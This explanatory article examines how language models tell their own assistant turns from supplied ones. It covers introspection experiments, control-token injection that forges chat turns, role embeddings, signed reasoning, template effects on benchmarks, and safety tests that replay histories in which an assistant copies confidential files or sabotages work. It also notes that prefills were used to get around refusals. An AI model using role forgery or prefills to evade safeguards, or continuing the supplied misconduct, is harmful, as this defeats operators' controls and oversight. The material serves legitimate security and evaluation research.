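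These results don't necessarily conflict with the 95% for Claude Opus 4.5, because the models are different and Opus's "reasoning" was in its visible answer, where such a block is unusual. That reasoning was also an argument against a stable preference, whereas paraphrasing a step in a maths problem leaves the conclusion the same. Companies do not let outside researchers edit the hidden reasoning of their leading models, so it is unclear whether those models would notice an edit.

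### Prefilled words and earlier activations

Behavioural tests can't show whether a model compares supplied text with something it had meant to write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) looked for such a comparison by changing the activations of Claude models.

Lindsey showed models a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey then prefilled a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it or it was an accident. The models usually said it was an accident.

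Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a representation of "bread" to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefilled word. To obtain this representation, Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words. Claude Opus 4.1 now often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for having thought of bread. The conversation text was the same in both tests, so the difference must have come from the activations.

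The effect depended on timing, and there was no similar effect when the representation was added after the prefilled word, while the model was reading the question about it. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, and it was larger in Opus 4 and 4.1 than in older models. Lindsey concludes that these models check the word against an earlier "intention", meaning their prediction of what they would say.

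The injection might instead have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" became a reasonable answer. Lindsey checked that the models could still repeat the sentence correctly. This shows that they could read its words, but the injection could still have changed how they understood it. Lindsey also used only one wording of the question. He describes this kind of introspection as highly unreliable.

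*From Simulation to Enaction*, which Lindsey wrote with Asvin G., reports a related result for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers asked the model to think of a food and prefilled "Haggis is". In five subject areas where the model reliably noticed such prefills, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its answer had been prefilled. When the researchers replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those for a request to describe haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

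The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it has to give the verdict. But the stored activations represent the user's question as well as any intention, and an answer about haggis looks less suspicious after a question about haggis. The result therefore shows that the model compares the answer with the question, but not necessarily with a separate intention.

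### What counts as recognising one's own text

Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* measures this with entropy, which is the uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is 0 if one token is certain, and about 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. The researchers gave five instruct models one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The difference was largest under the assistant label, but Llama 3.1 70B also showed it with the user label and with no template. The difference was almost absent in the smallest models, and the base version of Llama didn't show it.

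This implicit recognition is separate from what the model says when asked. When the researchers isolated the part of the activation change that lay along the directions for entropy and surprise, it had no effect on whether Llama said its answer had been prefilled. The rest of the change had the full effect. A model can therefore process its own text differently and still fail to identify it, which fits with models' bias when rating their own patches.

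A model's activations, including any "intention" before the sentence, depend only on the tokens and not on who wrote them, so none of these mechanisms is a memory of having written something. Lindsey had to alter the activations directly to change the intention without changing the text. In ordinary use, a model that checks a sentence against an earlier intention can judge whether it would probably have written the sentence, but not whether it actually did.

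"Recognising one's own text" can mean several things. A model that spots the passage about LangChain has detected an anomaly, which any reader could do. A model that notices a hidden tag has detected a fault in the researchers' software. A model that flags a phrase as unlike its own writing has used some information about its style, although another model given enough of its answers might do as well. Only this last case has much to do with the self, and even there the model is estimating how typical the text is.

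Surface clues may be enough for a model to act on, but they also make it possible to mislead the model. Wang and colleagues gave each model five of its own untampered answers to imitate when it wrote the supplied text. Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to 0% for the start of an answer, and from 9% to 0% for past turns. Sonnet 4.5's rate for reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Because the models wrote the supplied text themselves, these results could mean either that they failed to detect the tampering or that they correctly recognised their own writing.

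## How authorship can be marked or checked outside the wording

Wording is an unreliable guide to who wrote an assistant turn, because supplied text can imitate a model's style so closely that the model no longer flags it. Developers can mark or check the source of text during tokenization, inside the model, or when a request reaches the server. Most of these measures protect only the role label. Signed reasoning blocks show what the model generated, but they don't cover its answers.

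### Markers typed into a message

A user can forge a message by typing out a control token if the tokenizer converts that text into the real token. Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compares this to SQL injection, where someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

The remedy is to encode typed markers as ordinary text. In Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model, the written form of the assistant marker is the word "assistant" between vertical bars and angle brackets. Willison encoded it both ways:

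| Where the characters come from | Correct encoding |
|---|---|
| The template | 32001 |
| A message | 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958 |

In the second row, the model receives punctuation and pieces of a word (29989 is the vertical bar), so no new message starts. Many programs wrongly produce 32001 in both cases.

Since August 2023, the Transformers library has had a setting, `split_special_tokens=True`, that makes the tokenizer break up control markers and encode them as ordinary text. It has to apply only to the messages. If a program joins the whole conversation into one string before encoding it, the tokenizer can't distinguish the template's markers from typed ones. It then breaks up the template's markers if the setting is on, or converts typed markers into control tokens if it is off. Willison expected the library's chat-template function to handle this correctly but had not seen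 that confirmed. Developers can test their own software by formatting a message that contains a typed marker and checking whether the control token's number appears inside the encoded message.

Mistral avoids the problem by never encoding its markers as text. In the method that Mistral's *Control Tokens* describes, the software encodes each message separately and puts the marker numbers between the results. If OPEN and CLOSE stand for the markers around a user message, and BEGIN and END for the tokens that start the sequence and end an answer, the conversation about Australia becomes:

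> BEGIN + OPEN + encode("What is the capital of Australia?") + CLOSE + encode("The capital of Australia is Sydney") + END + OPEN + encode("Is that right?") + CLOSE

Everything a user types goes through `encode`, which returns only ordinary tokens. Each marker also takes one token, compared with about three in Mistral's first format, which wrote the markers as text. As a side effect, some of Mistral's tokenizers add a space at the start of each separately encoded piece.

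With correct encoding, the text of a message can't open a new turn. But the client still chooses each message's role, so if a developer makes up an assistant turn, the template puts genuine control tokens around it. Ye and colleagues also found that a plain statement about who is speaking, without any control tokens, can change the role the model assigns to a text.

### A role label on every token

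A template marks a role only at the edges of a message, so the model has to identify the role of a word 2,000 tokens into an answer from the header at the start. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) proposes adding the role label to every token instead.

A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before its first layer. The method adds a second embedding that depends on the type of text. If token $t$ has vocabulary number $x_t$ and label $h_t$, the model's first layer receives

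$$e_t = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_t] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_t]$$

where $E^{\text{Tok}}$ is the usual table of token embeddings and $E^{\text{Seg}}$ is a new table with one row for each label. The paper uses four labels, numbered 0 to 3, for different levels of authority. Suppose that "Sydney" has the embedding (0.6, −0.2), the user label adds (0.1, 0.3), and the assistant label adds (−0.2, 0.1). These numbers are invented, and real embeddings have thousands of entries. "Sydney" then enters the model as (0.7, 0.1) in a user message and as (0.4, −0.1) in an assistant message.

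In ChatML, changing the role of the message about Sydney changed one token in its header. With segment embeddings, the same change would affect the input at every token of the message. The model's reply would then depend on the labels as well as the tokens, so its probability becomes $P(y \mid x, h)$. Two histories with identical tokens but different labels could lead to different replies.

The extra computation is tiny. With four labels and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the new table has 16,384 entries, or about 0.0002% of the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model. Changing the software takes more work, because developers have to train the table with the rest of the model during supervised fine-tuning and the server has to send a label with every token. *ASIDE* (2025), short for "architectural separation of instructions and data", also builds the distinction into the model's architecture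 instead of relying on the prompt.

The serving software assigns segment labels and users can't type them, so they reliably record which message each token came from. The model still has to learn how much weight to give them. Later layers combine the label with everything else in the text, including style, so even a strong label at the input doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

The labels don't identify the author either if the server takes them from the message list, because a supplied assistant turn gets the same label as one the model generated. A developer could add a separate label for supplied text, but the server would need a record of what the model had generated.

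### Ranking instructions by role

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority when they conflict. The system message usually ranks first, followed by the user's messages, the assistant's earlier text, and tool results. A training example might include a tool result containing a web page with an instruction to send money, and a target answer that ignores that instruction and continues the user's task.

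This training works only if the model recognises the role of each passage. In Ye and colleagues' tests, style affected this recognition more than the tags did. Segment embeddings are meant to make the role clearer, so they complement the training.

The hierarchy can't govern much of the influence of earlier assistant turns, because that influence doesn't come from instructions. When GPT-5.2 kept the old distance setting in its t-SNE code, the user hadn't mentioned the setting, so there was no conflict for the hierarchy to resolve. The hierarchy also ranks turns by their role label, so an assistant turn has the same rank whether or not the model wrote it.

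### The end of prefilled answers

Anthropic once encouraged developers to write the start of Claude's answer. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended starting the answer with an opening brace to make Claude return JSON without an introduction. Another example asked for Claude's favourite colour and supplied the start of an answer, ending with "it would be green because".

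Claude models since 4.6, as well as Claude Mythos Preview, reject requests that end with a partial assistant message, known as a prefill. The API returns error 400, its general code for an invalid request. Older models still accept prefills, except when their reasoning is on. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models now follow instructions well enough that most tasks that used prefills no longer need them. Anthropic doesn't give security as a reason there, although its list of former uses includes getting around unnecessary refusals.

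| What developers used a prefill for | What Anthropic recommends instead |
|---|---|
| Getting JSON or one of a fixed set of labels | Structured outputs, which restrict the answer to a given format, or a tool that accepts only the valid labels |
| Skipping an introduction | An instruction in the system prompt, and removing any introduction that still appears |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clear request in the user's message |
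| Continuing an interrupted answer | A user message that quotes the end of the answer and asks Claude to continue, or a new attempt |
| Repeating reminders in long conversations | Reminders in the user's turn, in tool results or in a summary |

The fourth replacement moves text from the assistant's turn into a quotation by the user, the same change as in the two versions of the Sydney conversation. In Tsui's tests, models corrected far more errors in a user's message than in their own turn, so Claude might be more critical of a quoted fragment than of one it had to continue.

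The rule stops clients from writing the opening words of Claude's next message. Developers can still write the assistant messages that come earlier in the conversation.

If a program accidentally leaves an assistant message last, the Transformers library continues it without warning, whereas Claude's API now returns an error. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of Google's coding agent Antigravity reported that sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ran normally for several minutes and then failed. Sonnet's error message was that the conversation must end with a user message. One user lost 130 credits and another lost 500 without getting a result.

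The users suspected that Antigravity had added an incomplete assistant message to the history and sent it as the last turn. That fits the error message, but nobody from Google confirmed it in the thread. One user got around the problem by sending a short message such as "continue" after a long response, so the conversation ended with a user turn.

### Signed reasoning at Anthropic

AI companies encrypt the reasoning that clients send back with each request, so that clients can't read or change it. Anthropic also uses the signature on each reasoning block to verify that Claude generated the block. If the API returns a block with an empty text field, any text a developer adds there has no effect.

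Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* lists different errors for different kinds of change. If the client has cut off or altered the signature, the API reports that the signature is invalid. If the client has edited or dropped a reasoning block in the latest assistant message, the API reports that these blocks "cannot be modified". On newer models, the API also checks for changes to the content before each reasoning block, and the resulting error usually names what changed, such as the system prompt or the first message that differs.

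Claude's visible answers have no signature. The newer check protects them indirectly, because editing an old answer invalidates every reasoning block after it. But it only detects changes to earlier turns, so it can't establish that Claude wrote them. If a developer's first request includes a supplied assistant turn that names Sydney as the capital, Claude reasons about the next question with that turn in its input, and later requests pass the check as long as the turn stays the same.

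Clients can also include turns from other companies' models. Anthropic says such a turn should be added to the end of the conversation as ordinary text and tool calls, which keeps Claude's earlier reasoning valid. The documentation doesn't describe any marker that would let Claude recognize the turn as another model's.

For the 5.2 models, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a reasoning block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one. In any other account, the API drops the block without an error. Anthropic explains that this protects people who share a transcript or have one leaked, because reasoning can contain private information that isn't visible in the transcript. If someone who collects Claude's reasoning to train other models is banned, the restriction also makes it harder for them to continue from a new account.

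These checks cause problems for agent software that rewrites its history. Common examples are summarising old turns while keeping recent ones, adding a reminder and later removing it, and changing the list of tools mid-session. Anthropic thinks summarising by the client is probably the most common reason developers need to change their code, and it offers summarising that runs on its own servers. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, forwards the error to the developer and doesn't remove the blocks itself. It advises developers to add to the history and never edit it.

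### Encrypted reasoning at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI returns encrypted reasoning to clients that request it, mainly for conversations it does not store. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, tells developers who use tools to send back everything since the last user message "untouched". It doesn't explain which changes the server would detect.

Some of these checks are known from the errors they cause. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) described one in LiteLLM, which distributes requests over several accounts. When a follow-up request went to a different OpenAI organisation from the first, the server rejected the encrypted reasoning with an organisation mismatch error. In *Codex App*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent got the same error after hitting a usage limit and switching from a ChatGPT login to an API key. Another user replied that the session could continue only if the reasoning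 was deleted from the stored conversation, and that its tool calls might then fail too. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post from 2026, found that OpenAI and Anthropic rejected altered reasoning blocks but accepted unaltered ones from other accounts, so OpenAI's organisation check may not apply everywhere.

OpenAI also has an unencrypted label for assistant messages, the `phase` field, which marks a message as an intermediate update or the final answer. Clients that replay the history themselves should keep the original values, because without them the model may treat an update as its final answer. The label affects how the model interprets a message but isn't evidence of who wrote it.

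Google attaches encrypted "thought signatures" to parts of Gemini's responses. Google's *Thought signatures*, which covers Gemini 3, gives the example of a user who asks Gemini to check a flight and book a taxi if the flight is delayed. Gemini looks up the flight, and the server attaches signature A to that call. The flight is delayed, so Gemini books a taxi, and the server attaches signature B to this call. When the client sends back the booking result, it must include both signatures, or the request fails.

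Once the user writes a new message, the server no longer checks A and B. It never requires the signatures on ordinary text, but leaving them out may make Gemini's answers worse.

A tool call has no signature if another model made it or if the client ran the tool itself. For these cases, Google publishes a placeholder value that turns the check off, though it strongly discourages developers from inserting such calls. The check can therefore catch software that has lost Gemini's reasoning, but a request that passes may still contain calls that Gemini never made.

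| | Claude | OpenAI's models | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client receives in encrypted form | The full reasoning in each block | Reasoning, if the client asks for it | Reasoning, attached to tool calls and to the end of other responses |
| What can make a request fail | Altered reasoning or, on newer models, a change to the earlier conversation | Altered reasoning, or reasoning from another organisation | A missing signature on a tool call in the current turn |
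| Turns from another company's model | Allowed as text and tool calls | Not covered in the reasoning guide | Allowed, with a placeholder for tool calls in the current turn |
| Protection for old answers | Indirect, on newer models | None described | None |

At all three companies, the assistant's earlier answers are unsigned, so whoever sends the history can forge them. A company could sign these answers as well, but it would then have to either reject the invented examples and edited histories that many applications rely on or label them for the model. Labelling seems more practical because it would keep those uses possible, though the model would still have to learn what the label meant.

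### Models that anyone can run

Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the whole token sequence. Hugging Face's library can return the formatted conversation as plain text, which the operator can edit before passing it to the model. vLLM still supports prefills through its `continue_final_message` option. The operator can also write inside the reasoning block, whereas Anthropic's signatures prevent this for Claude.

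Signatures protect a company against its clients, but they would add little for an open model, because its operator runs both the server and the client and could turn off any check. Correctly encoding control tokens is still worthwhile, because it protects the operator against users and text from the web.

Operators can keep a better record of authorship than most API customers can by saving the tokens the model sampled, as in the token-in, token-out method. They then know exactly which parts of a conversation the model generated, but anyone else who reads the transcript has to trust the operator's record.

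## How template choice changes benchmark scores

A benchmark score depends on the exact tokens in the prompt as well as on the model's weights. Two researchers who test the same model on the same questions can get different scores if their software formats the questions differently. The difference is often only a point or two, but in one recent experiment it was more than 50 points.

### Settings in the evaluation harness

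Many researchers run benchmarks with the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program that builds the prompts, sends them to a model and scores the results. For a multiple-choice question, the model doesn't have to write anything. The harness compares the probabilities of the possible answers and picks the most likely one:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \; p(d \oplus a \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is an answer such as "B", and $d$ is the delimiter, the text between the prompt and the answer. Accuracy is the share of questions for which $\hat{a}$ is correct.

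The harness sends plain text unless the researcher adds `--apply_chat_template`, which puts the prompt into the model's chat format and changes the delimiter $d$ from a space to nothing. *Chat Template Delimiter Handling Update*, a note on the change, explains that a base model should predict a space and then the answer, whereas chat formats handle the spacing themselves. The tokens " B" and "B" are different, and an assistant message normally starts without a space.

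For example, after the assistant header, a model might give "B" a probability of 0.70 and "A" 0.25, but " B" only 0.0002 and " A" 0.0003 (these numbers are invented). The harness would pick B if it scored the letters without the leading space, but A if it included the space, even though the model would almost never produce either letter with a space before it. Before the change, the harness used the space even with a chat template, so scores from those versions may not be comparable with newer ones.

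This method needs the probabilities of individual tokens. According to the harness's guide to chat templates, the method doesn't work with APIs that accept only a list of messages. Researchers who use these APIs have to let the model write a response and then extract the answer, so the score also depends on whether the model puts its answer where the software looks for it.

### One question in three formats

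Benchmarks often put a few solved questions, called worked examples, before the real one. The following prompts ask for the capital of Australia after two such examples. They use the harness's default layout as *Prompt Formats*, another page of its documentation, describes it, with two options instead of four to save space. LINE, START and END again stand for a line break and ChatML's two markers. Without a template, the prompt is:

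> Question: What is H2O? LINE A. Salt LINE B. Water LINE Answer: B LINE LINE Question: Which planet is larger? LINE A. Jupiter LINE B. Mars LINE Answer: A LINE LINE Question: What is the capital of Australia? LINE A. Sydney LINE B. Canberra LINE Answer:

With the template and everything in one user message, it becomes:

> START user LINE Question: What is H2O? LINE A. Salt LINE B. Water LINE Answer: B LINE LINE Question: Which planet is larger? LINE A. Jupiter LINE B. Mars LINE Answer: A LINE LINE Question: What is the capital of Australia? LINE A. Sydney LINE B. Canberra LINE Answer: END LINE START assistant LINE

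With alternating user and assistant turns, it is:

> START user LINE Question: What is H2O? LINE A. Salt LINE B. Water LINE Answer: END LINE START assistant LINE B END LINE START user LINE Question: Which planet is larger? LINE A. Jupiter LINE B. Mars LINE Answer: END LINE START assistant LINE A END LINE START user LINE Question: What is the capital of Australia? LINE A. Sydney LINE B. Canberra LINE Answer: END LINE START assistant LINE

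In the last version, the example answers "B" and "A" are complete assistant messages. The model receives them as its own earlier replies, although they come from the benchmark. In this history, the assistant answers every question correctly with a single letter, which gives the model a strong pattern to continue.

When the template is on, the harness presents few-shot examples as alternating turns by default, and `--fewshot_as_multiturn false` puts them back into one message. Turning on the template alone therefore changes three things at once: the control tokens, the space before the answer, and the speaker who gives the example answers. The `gen_prefix` setting prefills the assistant turn with text such as "The answer is:" after the header. `--write_out` prints the resulting prompts so that researchers can check them.

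### Examples in one message or in alternating turns

*Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared the two placements on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions. It used the same two worked examples throughout and four wordings of the instructions. Every model received its own chat template in all conditions. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four wordings.

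| Model | No examples | Examples in one message | Examples as alternating turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 67% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 54% | 73% |
| Falcon3 3B | 86% | 88% | 88% |

In the first three models, the examples lowered accuracy when they were in the user's message and raised it when they were given as earlier turns. Llama 3.2 3B's average with the examples in one message combines scores between 75% and 78% for three of the wordings with a score of 36.6% for the fourth. With alternating turns, the model scored 89.5% on the fourth wording.

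A difference this large can change which model looks better. On ARC-Easy, Llama 3.2 3B was 3.8 points ahead of Qwen2 1.5B without examples but 16.6 points behind with two examples in the message. Li and Ni did not test Qwen2 1.5B with alternating turns, but that format would have to raise its score by about five points for it to stay ahead of Llama. Across four benchmarks and 270 pairs of models, Li and Ni found 16 such reversals, most of which involved Llama 3.2 3B.

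The paper doesn't explain why putting the examples in a single message lowers scores so much. A model may use the example answers better when they appear to be its own, or the control tokens may separate the examples from the real question more clearly than a blank line does. Putting each example in its own user message would help to distinguish these explanations, because it would keep the boundaries but remove the assistant label. The experiment also covered only small models and a single pair of examples.

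Even where accuracy stays the same, the placement can affect other measurements. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models a set of clues either over several turns or as a summary in one message. The average difference in accuracy was below one point. But in one guessing task, the probability that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to its answer being true fell from 81% to 52% with the summary. (The summary also shortened the text, so the turns may not be the only cause.)

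### With and without the template

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) is mainly about skipping and repeating a model's layers, but it includes a direct test of the chat template. Six models answered maths problems after seeing one worked example, "What is 1+1?", and had to put the final answer in a box within 50 tokens. The first two columns use the same 200 questions and prompt. The last column comes from a separate test on 10,000 questions, with different wording and a different grading program.

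| Model | No template | Template, example in the user's message | Template, example as an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 22.5% | 7.0% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.0% | 20.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 34.0% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40.0% | 1.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.5% | 2.5% | 18.8% |

The paper concludes from the first two columns that the template lowers accuracy in all six models, and leaves it out of its other experiments. The last column suggests that the effect depends on where the example is. Differences of a few points between that column and the others mean little, because the scores without a template also differed by up to 7 points between the 200 questions and the full 10,000. But the gap between Qwen3 32B's 1.0% and 51.4% is too large to explain that way.

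The 50-token limit probably accounts for most of this. A chat model tends to explain its working before answering, and the limit cuts it off. Without a template, 38.6% of Qwen3 32B's answers to the full set of questions had no box, compared with 0.2% when the example was an earlier assistant turn containing only a boxed number. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens, still without a template, increased the model's accuracy on the hardest questions from 5.6% to 37.0%.

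Prefilling the start of the answer had a similar effect. With the template and no worked example, Qwen3 8B scored 5.1%, and 91.2% of its answers had no box. With the prefill, it scored 31.6%. The model could do the maths in both cases, so the lower score is a poor measure of its ability.

Templates can raise scores as well as lower them. In *The Price of Format* (2025), full chat formatting made models' answers less diverse than simple prompting did, but a separate model rated them higher. Plain natural-language instructions scored higher still, so the benefit did not depend on special tokens. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) compared how strongly Qwen2.5 models preferred the better of two answers. The template greatly strengthened this preference in two of the instruct models, but the instruct model's preference remained stronger than the base model's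 at every size.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a set of English and French models, reports the higher of the two scores for each model and task. This avoids penalising a model for a format that doesn't suit it. But picking the higher score overestimates performance on average, because some of the difference between scores is chance, and models whose scores vary most between formats gain the most. Publishing both scores would avoid this problem and show readers how sensitive each model is to format.

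### The same model from different providers

Anyone can host an open-weight model, and customers usually assume that all copies behave alike. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, tests this with a program that sends 4,000 requests to a provider and counts the tool calls. Moonshot's own API made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the same test produced only 218 valid calls when an engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM.

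To find the cause, the engineer formatted the prompts with the model's template outside vLLM and sent vLLM the finished text. Most of the failures disappeared, so the model itself was not at fault. There were three problems:

- **A missing generation prompt.** For security, vLLM passes a template only the settings that its code explicitly declares. Kimi's code accepted `add_generation_prompt` without declaring it, so vLLM dropped the setting without an error. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of starting a reply.
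- **Stray text in earlier assistant turns.** If an old tool call had no accompanying text, vLLM turned the empty text into a list. The template expected plain text and printed the list's code into the assistant's message.
- **Unfamiliar labels on old tool calls.** Kimi K2 expects each call in the history to have an identifier in a certain form. If another system had written the history in a different form, the model sometimes copied that form, and vLLM then discarded its otherwise valid call. Moonshot's API rewrites old identifiers before the model receives them.

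After the first two problems were fixed, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). About a quarter of the model's attempts were still invalid, partly because it called tools that appeared in the history but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's API prevents this by restricting which tokens the model can generate, so the remaining gap is not purely a template effect.

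Sampling settings caused other differences. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange benchmark scores users reported for K2 Thinking to wrong settings. Moonshot now enforces a temperature of 1.0 (which controls sampling randomness) and checks that clients send back the model's reasoning, but it still found widespread differences between providers after these changes. Its newer test suite checks the settings first, then tests images, long answers and tool calls separately. The long answers can reveal errors from quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory.

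OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had similar problems. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports results from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ran the model on the AIME 2025 maths competition 32 times with each provider. The median score was 93.3% at six providers, 83.3% at Amazon, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI.

CompactifAI serves heavily compressed models, which probably explains its score. Azure's score was low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, so the model used medium effort instead of high. In the Harmony format, the effort level is a line in the system message, so this was a fault in the prompt. Azure fixed it, and its score rose to 93.3% within days. Amazon scored 80.0% in the updated results, and Willison gives no cause.

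Nils Durner, a blogger who tests these models, ran security evaluations of gpt-oss-20b on two setups and found differences of 10 points or more. One setup used the Transformers library on a consumer graphics card and the other used vLLM on a data-centre card, so either the software or the hardware could have caused the differences.

OpenAI now offers providers a tool-calling test. According to OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a correct setup should produce no invalid requests and succeed in over 90% of cases. OpenAI calls this a smoke test that can't guarantee accuracy, and recommends running full benchmarks too. *DiFR* (2025) uses a more general method, which compares a provider's output token by token with that of a trusted local copy. In a test of five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, some differed from the local copy much more than others. This method can detect that a provider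 is running something different, but can't identify whether the cause is the template, the precision or another setting.

### Measuring template faults separately

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of the serving program by running five open models on six such programs. They used the same hardware and 16-bit weights throughout, always chose the most likely token, and applied the chat template themselves before passing the prompt on. One model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, still scored from 61.9% to 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

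Two hidden defaults caused much of the variation. Some programs added a start-of-text token to prompts that already had one. Ollama, a popular program for running models on personal computers, also penalised repeated words. The table shows how much correcting each fault raised the GSM8K score.

| Fault | Model | Program | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled start-of-text token | Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama | 8.34 |
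| Doubled start-of-text token | DeepSeek 7B | Ollama | 7.35 |
| Doubled start-of-text token | DeepSeek 7B | LMDeploy | 4.70 |
| Repetition penalty | Llama 3.1 8B | Ollama | 1.67 |
| Repetition penalty | DeepSeek 7B | Ollama | 11.67 |

Llama scored 9.9 points lower on Ollama than on the Transformers library, so the one extra token accounts for most of that gap. For the DeepSeek model, the two corrections add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so their effects must overlap. The token didn't affect Qwen3 4B because its template doesn't use one.

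The remaining differences came from how each program does its arithmetic, and they were smaller and harder to fix than the template fault. Correcting them raised some scores and lowered others, by up to 3.5 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. That is seven of its 198 questions.

Other faults are easy to introduce but harder to measure, such as adding or omitting a default system message. The prompt that OpenAI published with Harmony tells the model that it is ChatGPT, as Durner's *OpenAI GPT-OSS open weights model released* (2025) notes, and a provider might leave this out. In the maths test with six models, the template condition added a system message for the Qwen2.5 models but not for Qwen3 8B, so the Qwen2.5 drops of 2 and 7.5 points could come partly from the message. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that putting system instructions in the user's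 message can also lower performance, and that some servers silently cut off the end of a prompt that is too long, which would remove the generation prompt.

A developer can also revise a template after release. Moonshot fixed Kimi K2's template without changing the weights, so two people who downloaded "Kimi K2" a few weeks apart could get very different results on the same version of vLLM. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) traced one of its own false results to a template that Qwen2.5-Coder had inherited. The researchers pinned the template, model revision and software versions for their experiments because the behaviour they measured can change between versions.

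Hand-written copies of a template can drift from the original. The Laguna developers used one program to format conversations for reinforcement learning and another for their public service. Their *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing line break or an extra space can noticeably harm the deployed model. Each time the model generates output during reinforcement learning, their software formats the conversation so far with the public template and checks that the result exactly matches the text stored from the run. Researchers who write their own version of a template for a benchmark can run the same check on a few sample conversations. Raschka recommends using a single formatting function for training, evaluation and deployment, which removes the need for a second copy.

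### What a report should record

Few papers give enough detail to reproduce their prompts. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search more than 35,000 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 9,018 in which the researchers had run open models themselves. Only 3,860, or 43%, had a working GitHub repository that listed the software it needed. These lists often leave out exact versions and don't show what the prompt looked like. Of the 2,257 papers that offered no code, 36% named the program used to serve the model.

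A reproducible report needs the following:

| Record | Example of what it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The template file, its hash and the model revision | Kimi K2's template before and after the fix |
| One complete prompt, including worked examples and any system message | Example answers presented as the assistant's own turns |
| The token numbers of that prompt | A doubled start-of-text token, or a space before the answer |
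| Whether reasoning from earlier turns stays in the history | The 23-point difference that MiniMax measured on Tau^2 |
| Versions of the harness, the serving program and the tokenizer library | The old vLLM that ignored reasoning effort |
| Sampling settings and weight precision | Ollama's repetition penalty, or CompactifAI's compression |

The LM Evaluation Harness results file has fields for the chat template and its hash, a short code computed from the template's text that changes if even one character does. These fields can be empty even after a run that used the template, so researchers should check them before publishing.

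The token IDs should come from the serving program. Ollama added its extra token after the researchers had submitted the finished prompt, so neither the text nor their own tokenizer would have shown it. Some hosted services return only the number of tokens in the prompt, but comparing that with a local count can still reveal an extra token or a hidden system message.

For hosted models, Pape and colleagues also recommend recording the provider, the date and any version code the service returns, because the provider can change its software at any time. They ask researchers to publish the result for each question as well as the average. Anyone who repeats the test can then find the questions where the two runs disagree and compare those prompts token by token.

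## Safety tests that supply or replay assistant turns

Benchmarks sometimes present worked examples as the assistant's earlier answers. Safety researchers also supply earlier assistant turns, to test how a model behaves in situations it rarely reaches by itself. For example, they give it a conversation history in which the assistant has started to copy confidential files, and see what it does next.

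Supplying the earlier turns takes far fewer runs than waiting for the situation to arise. Suppose a model begins to sabotage its work in one session out of 10,000. A researcher would have to run about a million sessions to see how 100 cases of sabotage continue, but could instead supply 100 histories directly. The researcher can also give the same histories to several models, or to one model before and after further training. However, the model did not write the turns that carry its label, so it may not react to them as it would to its own.

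### Continuing misconduct

The most direct design starts from a transcript that already contains misconduct, as in the continuation test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test's 500 transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether they looked real. Those that failed went back for revision. The model under test then added a single message, and Sonnet 4 graded whether the message continued the misconduct and whether it openly acknowledged that misconduct.

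A model that intended to misbehave would have trouble passing this test every time, because it would have to distinguish supplied misconduct from its own, object reliably to the supplied misconduct, and never object to its own by mistake.

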